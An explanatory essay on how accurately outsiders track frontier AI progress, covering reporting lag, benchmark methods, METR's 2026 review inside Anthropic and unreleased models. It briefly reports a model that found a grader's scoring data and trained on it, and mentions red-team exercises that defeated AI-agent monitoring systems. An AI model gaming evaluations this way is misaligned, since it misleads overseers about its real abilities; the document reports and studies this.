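# How accurately outsiders track progress in frontier AI

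## How news of a new AI capability reaches outsiders

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these systems, and their staff work with a new model before anyone else can try it. The frontier is therefore usually ahead of the public frontier, the best AI that the public can use. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, for example, that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model with gold-medal results in olympiad mathematics.

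Most people who judge the pace of AI, including academics, journalists, officials, forecasters and ordinary users, are outsiders with no routine access to a developer's unreleased models or internal data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that external observers and policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is going because most research happens inside the companies. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reporting lag is the time between a capability existing inside a developer and outsiders having usable evidence of it.

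### One model, stage by stage

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company published dates for several of the stages. The dates appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests.

During a training run, engineers save snapshots of the model and test them. Only staff see the results, and outsiders have rumours at most. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely.

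Anthropic began using the new model internally on 24 February 2026, when its best public model was Claude Opus 4.6, released nearly three weeks earlier. Employees using the new model in their daily work could see more of what it did than any test shows, but they misjudged it too. In the first weeks, some people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

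A few selected outsiders get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations, to METR (a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models) and to Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress). One outside test used an unpublished machine-learning task and checked whether the model could rediscover the insights behind it. Mythos Preview found four of the five insights and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find those four, but cautioned that the task was unusually easy to verify. Reviewers with deep access can also consult internal data and staff, but the public learns only what the company allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most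 informative.

Anthropic gave the model a restricted release on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It published the system card but offered the model only to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, but it did release a successor to the public. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. According to mythos.one, a site that follows these models, the safety-restricted Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's employees started using Mythos Preview.

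Other models take the stages in a different order. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI made its o3 model public knowledge in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so outsiders knew about it for four months before they could use it. Some models stay at the internal stage much longer. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, three models that had finished training between July and October were still unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

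### How outsiders measure a model

Once testers have access, they mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Leading models answered about 75% of them correctly in December 2024 and 85% by October 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates them, and testers switch to a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the resulting chart as many short lines that cannot be joined into a long-term trend.

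Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. Models can therefore be compared even if they were not all run on the same tests, provided that enough tests overlap. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150 on this scale. It gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, a score of 158, with an uncertainty interval of 155 to 166. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and can include unreleased models. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

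METR's answer is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run a model on each task about eight times, and fit a logistic curve to the results, a procedure that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. In simplified form, the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

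P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3 it came to around 110 minutes. The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter. Both figures refer to how long the task takes a human. Neither is a measure of how long the model can run.

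All of these scores depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software (the harness) that testers use to draw out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of testing GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a bare question and no reasoning mode, tools or web search. A low score in that test is weak evidence about what a stronger model can do with all three switched on. Small handicaps also compound. If nine separate choices each preserve 95% of performance and the losses are independent, 63% remains; if each preserves 90%, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that independence is a simplification, since one setting can make up for another.

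Independent figures for Mythos Preview came late and were imprecise. METR tested an early version in March 2026, and the public learned the result in May. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Epoch AI had not yet issued an official ECI score when Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so he relied on third-party estimates.

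### Papers, headlines and policy reports

Academic papers lag further, because a company may release several models while a single study goes from experiment to publication, and others then cite the study for years. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a composite case in which a clinical team tests the bare GPT-4o mini set-up and writes in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The weekend after publication, a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads the headline draws a reasonable conclusion from it, but without knowing which model the team tested or with what settings.

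News of a new AI capability can reach outsiders quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. The same day, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised an MIT Technology Review article about them. Readers of that summary learned of the results within hours, but third-hand, and the results covered only public models. Such results have a large audience. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart and AI companies competing for the best score on it.

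Official reports are the slowest to appear because they need experts to agree and governments to back them. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, when models trained to reason at length before answering were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, Bengio and colleagues, who work on the report, had concluded that one edition a year could not keep up with the field, and issued an interim update.

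### Level, rate and kind

The question of how accurate outsiders are combines three questions: what the best systems can do today, how fast that is changing, and which tasks the change affects. Someone can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

A person whose idea of AI comes from a chatbot of two years ago is wrong about how capable AI is now. The rate of progress is harder to check, partly because it depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), thezvi writes that public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump at Mythos Preview, but that adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. The measurements are also noisy. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours,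 double the previous leader's, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

Even the unit of measurement, the time a task takes a human, can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The data therefore do not support reading a steady doubling as a steady increase in ability over that range.

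Even with up-to-date numbers, an outsider who extends METR's trend to all office work misjudges which kinds of tasks it covers, because it rests mainly on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from the observation that AI capabilities differ greatly between types of task. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 results showed continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker performance where judgment counts. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

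### What a lag does to the picture

Write C(t) for the true capability of the frontier at time t and L(t) for the reporting lag. What outsiders see at time t is

A(t) = C(t − L(t))

and, by the chain rule, the slope they see is

dA/dt = C′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt)

In the first case, the lag is constant, so dL/dt is zero. If capability also grows steadily, outsiders underestimate its level by the growth rate times the lag, but they estimate the growth rate correctly. The next three calculations are illustrations that use assumed numbers.

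- Capability grows by 15 ECI points a year and outsiders are four months behind. They are 15 × 4/12 = 5 points too low, slightly more than the distance between GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).
- The time horizon doubles every four months and outsiders are six months behind. The true horizon is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the one they see, so a model that can handle 17-hour tasks looks like a 6-hour model. They still measure the doubling time correctly.
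- Capability grows by 20 points a year while the lag lengthens from three months to six. Now dL/dt is 3/12, and the apparent rate is 20 × (1 − 0.25) = 15 points. Over twelve months, outsiders have watched only nine months of progress. Their error in level has meanwhile doubled, from 5 points to 10.

A lengthening lag is the most troublesome case because outsiders can't distinguish it from a real slowdown at the frontier using public data. If companies instead start releasing models sooner after training, the lag shrinks, dL/dt turns negative, and progress looks faster than it is. When true progress speeds up, even a constant lag misleads outsiders about the rate for a while, since they still see the old slope until the lag has passed. A lag of known size is less of a problem because it can be corrected for, as epidemiologists routinely do with late case reports.

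Real progress is less steady than in these calculations. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, so people who follow only open-weight models have been that far behind too. The average gap was 8 points rather than 5.

### Errors in the other direction

Delayed news makes outsiders underestimate a rising capability. Other factors make them overestimate it, so their estimate can be about right only because the two errors partly cancel.

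Company claims are an obvious source. Anthropic reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents, but said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, according to The Decoder. The median guess among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was a little high. Companies can also understate capabilities, especially in safety documents, where a weaker model is the more welcome finding. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate that research.

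Selection is a subtler problem. The Mythos Preview system card has a section of model outputs that staff chose because they were striking, revealing or amusing. Such examples show that a model can behave a certain way, but not how often it does.

Tests can also overstate what models can do. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar for work that has to be reliable, and the time horizons for 80% success are much shorter. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that computers score all the tasks automatically, which rules out most of the open-ended work that people do. Both objections concern how capable models are, and at which tasks, more than how fast they improve, since Witkin grants that the 80% figures improve at a similar pace. Cheating can also inflate results. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos Preview found the data that the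 grader used for scoring and trained on it. Anthropic caught this and threw out the affected runs, but a less careful tester would have counted them as successes.

Outsiders can also overestimate progress on their own. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, used the published results for Mythos Preview to estimate a 50% time horizon of 87 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for the early version it tested was 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so nobody outside Anthropic could say with much confidence how far off the 87-hour estimate was.

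## METR's investigation inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

Outsiders seldom get to compare their view of AI progress with a developer's own data, but METR did so at Anthropic in 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. By then, people without such access had been arguing over the same two questions for seven months.

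### The argument over Mythos Preview

Much of the argument was about a single data point, the score of Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its progress by plotting the AECI scores of its best models against time and fitting a straight line. In its Claude Opus 4.7 system card, the company fitted the line to eight models, up to and including Opus 4.6, and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, a level the trend would have reached roughly five months later.

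Forecasting AI Futures calculated that the jump equalled 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, and inferred that Mythos Preview might be drastically better than its predecessors at speeding up AI research. Sceptics argued that if Mythos Preview was accelerating Anthropic's research, the next model should have benefited, but Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, scored only about 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error.

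That reasoning overlooks that Opus 4.7 was never on Anthropic's frontier, because Mythos Preview had a higher score. Anthropic measures acceleration by comparing the slope of its frontier before and after some date, and a smaller model can stay on the old line while the best models rise above it. The case for acceleration was also incomplete, since one high score fits either a steeper line or a single step up followed by the old slope. One would expect a step if, say, Anthropic had trained a much larger model than before and gained from its size only once. Only later models could show which had happened.

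Revenue data were no clearer. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

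Others tried to estimate directly how much AI was speeding up work inside the companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post published just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier expected a speed-up of about 2 times by early 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

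Thomas Kwa of METR made a higher estimate in July from public information. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

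These figures measure different things. Engineering speed is how quickly staff write code and set up experiments. A researcher's output also depends on having good ideas and judging results. The pace at which models improve depends on engineering speed, researchers' output and computing power, since a company that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for its chips to finish running experiments. An engineering speed-up of 1.6 and an overall speed-up of 1.2 could therefore both be right.

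In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it believed less than twice as fast. Zvi notes that by late September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, then gave 1.7. A reader who followed these documents closely would already have expected a much larger speedup than Greenblatt did before METR published anything.

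### The data METR examined

Scores can rise faster because a company is adding computing power more quickly, hiring more researchers, finding better training methods, or having AI do more of the work. METR needed data on each of these causes to separate them, and according to Zvi, it got most of what it asked for.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, along with sample tasks. It also shared historical data on its algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, and which staff deserved credit for which advances. To assess AI's contribution, METR had surveys by team, counts of code across the company, spending on running AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, whose agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive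 to share.

Outsiders had no scores for the three models that were still unreleased when METR published its report, which calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express notes that the report also covers an unreleased model from 2022, which extends the record further back.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. Such help is probably unavoidable when outsiders have eleven weeks to understand a large research organisation, but it gave Anthropic's staff some influence over how METR interpreted the evidence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that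 the companies give it access to models and free usage.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main measurement uses the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a passage of the report quoted by the Associated Press, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. If the earlier rate was close to the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic had published, the new rate would be about 26 points a year.

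METR also made an overall judgement that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval, particularly at the low end, because it covers doubts about whether the index measures the right thing as well as noise in the scores. METR's team did not fully agree on the estimate. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, attributes it to most of the staff on the project.

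The result went against METR's expectations. Each gain in AI tends to take more effort than the last, and progress has relied heavily on ever more computing power, so a doubling of the pace would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR was confident that training compute was not responsible for the speedup. Anthropic was still adding compute, which could explain why progress continued, but it was not doing so at an increasing rate.

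That left AI as the likely main cause. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but warned that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI's share had grown over time, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If the pace of research doubled from 1 to 2 and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's additional help would have been 1.2. That additional help therefore multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This is less than the headline doubling, and it is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much AI speeds up research. It is still not a comparison with a world without AI, because researchers already had some AI tools during the baseline period.

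Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

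### What the unreleased models changed

Infobae reports that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only to 1.9, from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. An outsider's estimate based on the system card would have been about 10% too low, but well inside METR's interval.

The unreleased models affected the shape of the trend more. Models 2, 3 and 4 came after Mythos Preview and stayed on the steeper trend, which is hard to reconcile with a one-time jump, a possibility the public models alone had not ruled out. They are also at the end of the series, where data points most influence the fitted slope.

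Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Zvi quotes, concluded that the acceleration becomes visible only once internal models are counted. This slightly overstates the case, because Anthropic had already published a ratio of 1.7. But outsiders had to take that ratio on trust, and they couldn't settle the question by testing the models available to them. Zvi was surprised that so many people hadn't expected the acceleration. The companies' staff had been saying for months that their private information pointed to fast progress, and he thought outsiders should have believed them sooner.

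### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered them with little thought, and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. A person's speedup on some tasks can also be much larger than their overall speedup. In a hypothetical case where AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of the time it used to, so the person is 1.85 times as fast overall.

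An outsider had raised a similar doubt in the spring about the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but technical employees who each did four hours of work in every hour without tiring. According to the rest of the post's title, a real fourfold gain would radically shorten the author's estimate of the time until far more powerful AI arrives. The post also criticized Anthropic for leaving unclear what it meant by productivity and whether the company itself endorsed the figure.

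Better measurements of individual productivity are hard to get. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) tried to update the result a year later, but it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but called its data only very weak evidence of how much. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers about the increase in the value of what they produced, which may differ from the increase in their speed.

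The AECI result does not depend on these self-reports. METR described the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but the answers ranged up to 12 times, so they would be consistent with many other values.

### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that make its case for how dangerous its current models are. In August 2026 it produced both a public and a private version. METR read both, along with other unpublished data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

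The public version was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi called it a moderately positive development, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its assessment because its most concrete tests were nearly saturated. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* observed that the report's chart showed capabilities rising faster than linearly, although Anthropic maintained that it had not reached its own threshold.

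That threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The post quotes its definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which compares the present with the past. Benzinga, however, says Anthropic's August judgement compared the present pace with the pace the same work would have without AI. On METR's central figures, the first comparison gives a ratio of about 2 and the second about 1.7. People who accept all of METR's numbers could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the report and the policy together and thought that it had.

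METR's comparison shows which way the public version erred, but outsiders can't calculate how far it misled careful readers of the August report, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of the difference between "less than twice" in August and "about twice" in October may also be real change over those two months.

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. That pilot report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review (METR, 2025). For a report on Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, METR again worked from an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

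Of METR's reviews, the one from May 2026 bears most on the pace of progress. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

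The May review was also out of date when it came out. It covered models up to Opus 4.6, and METR said it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's employees had already been using for ten weeks. Reviewers who respond to a company's document are limited to the period it covers. In the autumn, METR instead chose its own questions and looked at models that had only just finished training.

### Redactions

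Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Zvi describes this as METR's only recourse. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed passages including METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and its detailed description of the data it had seen. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

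McCandlish defended the decision on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the company withheld the exact causes of the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had decided correctly, but he was still weighing the pros and cons.

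The second reason is serious, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would help anyone who wanted to do so. It is less persuasive as grounds for withholding the size of the acceleration, because a more precise estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving would not tell a competitor how to catch up. One of the two reasons also serves the company's interests and the other everyone's, and readers can't tell which one applied to a given redaction.

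METR acknowledged that, because of the redactions, the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal for questions of this importance. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Zvi takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. The hidden evidence did inform METR's conclusions, but it might not persuade everyone else, since the researchers who saw it found much of it ambiguous. Zvi also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would let people who had not agreed to the company's terms read the full report.

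### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies can train models on such tasks more easily because a computer can grade millions of attempts. Scores may therefore rise faster than ability in work that requires taste or judgement, so METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But it also noted evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

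The baseline is another weak point. METR's estimate is a ratio of recent growth to baseline growth, so it can be high because the baseline is low. METR saw reasons to think that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 was unusually slow. In the earlier illustration of 26 points a year, a normal rate of 16 points instead of 13.6 would reduce the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.6, with no change in the data on recent models.

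METR might also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Alternatively, it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. uncutnews.ch lists three reasons on each side from METR's report, and METR did not claim that they cancelled out.

METR's data covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind also doubled their pace. A company that starts slowly and then catches up with its rivals will accelerate even if the industry's frontier moves at a constant speed, much as total revenue in Todd's data could accelerate while each company grew steadily.

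METR estimates that the pace of progress changed around October 2025, but outsiders had no independent confirmation until November 2026. Secrecy explains only part of this thirteen-month delay. A change in slope only becomes clear after several models, and even Anthropic's own staff, who had every score, were still publishing estimates that rose from one system card to the next.

### Embedded evaluators

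On 12 September, a month into METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. As part of what it calls its commitment to pacing the frontier, Anthropic said it would take in embedded third-party evaluators, outside reviewers who work within the company. Anthropic has promised that this arrangement will last longer than METR's investigation, which had an end date.

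McCandlish wrote that METR's project began well before that commitment and is separate from it, though he considered it a good example of why evaluators are worth having. His statement of 5 November named no evaluator and gave no starting date. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast AI was progressing inside the company, where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

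METR's experience supports keeping evaluators inside AI companies continuously. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, so a single review goes out of date quickly. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks, which suggests that eleven weeks was barely enough to understand them. However, METR could not show the public most of its best evidence despite its unprecedented access, and embedded evaluators working under the same terms would have the same difficulty.

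Companies have some reason to be cautious about letting outsiders hold their data. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Narrower forms of inside access already exist. In March 2026 METR published a three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR employee tried to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. They found vulnerabilities there too, but the exercise tested OpenAI's monitoring and did not measure how fast its models were improving.

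## Models that were built but not released

METR's reviewers could examine three finished Anthropic models that the public could not use. For most unreleased models, outsiders have only company announcements, leaks and guesswork. They want to know the internal-public gap, the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. This gap differs from the reporting lag, because a company can publish what a model has done long before releasing it.

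### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

OpenAI was already holding models back in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released the full model in November. Outsiders knew how well the full model performed before then, because OpenAI had published its results in February.

Outsiders knew little about GPT-4 before OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. The model had finished training in August 2022, according to its system card. On 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a model from the older GPT-3.5 series, so nearly everyone trying to find out that winter what the best AI could do was testing a system that OpenAI had already surpassed. OpenAI later reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the top tenth. Some people had used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft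 had built an early version into its Bing search engine in February and confirmed this only on the day GPT-4 was released.

Each gap below starts on the earliest date the model is known to have existed inside the company and ends at its general release. If the model is still unreleased, the gap ends on the last date a source described it as unreleased. The brackets show whether the evidence is a company's statement (including one published in the press), a press report, or an inference.

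| Model | Earliest known internal date | First usable public evidence | General release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (company) | February 2023, in Bing (company) | March 2023 (company) | 7 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | May to July 2025 (inference) | July 2025 (company) | None identified (inference) | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (company) | 7 April 2026 (company) | None; successor on 9 June 2026 (press) | 3.5 to the successor |
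| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 (company) | 1 August 2026 (company) | Early September 2026 (press) | At least 1 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 8 September 2026 (press) | 8 September 2026 (press) | None by 29 November 2026 (press) | At least 2.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 (company) | 28 September 2026 (company) | None by 18 November 2026 (company) | At least 1.7 |
| Claude version reportedly used on the Riemann hypothesis | 6 October 2026 (inference) | 20 November 2026 (press) | None by 24 November 2026 (press) | At least 1.6 |

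The gap was seven months for GPT-4 and about one for GPT-6 Astra, but this is weak evidence that it has shrunk. Those are the only two models here with a general release of their own, and comparing only released models leaves out the ones that companies hold longest. The starting dates also mark different events. OpenAI gave the month in which GPT-4 finished training, whereas the earliest known date for its recent models is usually the day it announced something they had done. They must have existed before then, so most of the recent gaps are minimums.

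### Mathematics from unreleased models

Much of the public evidence about unreleased models now comes from mathematics, since an expert can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or other tools. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former olympiad winners gave the proofs 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Prediction markets had given an AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold by the end of the year, on slightly stricter criteria.

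Outsiders were clearly behind on the olympiad result, but so were many insiders. In a post reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, an OpenAI researcher wrote that people at a frontier lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new and had surprised even many of the company's own researchers. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people had spent only two months on the final push. The result is therefore poor evidence of a long hidden lead.

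*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI then ran an internal model, in February, on ten research-level problems that specialists had set. On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra, which became GPT-6 Astra a month later. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an existing OpenAI model.

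On September 8th OpenAI made a much larger claim when it published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times). Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Credit is also disputed, as two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their ideas, which the company denies.

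#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company estimated that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Nearly all the results each came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Scientific American, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Navier–Stokes solution had taken a swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

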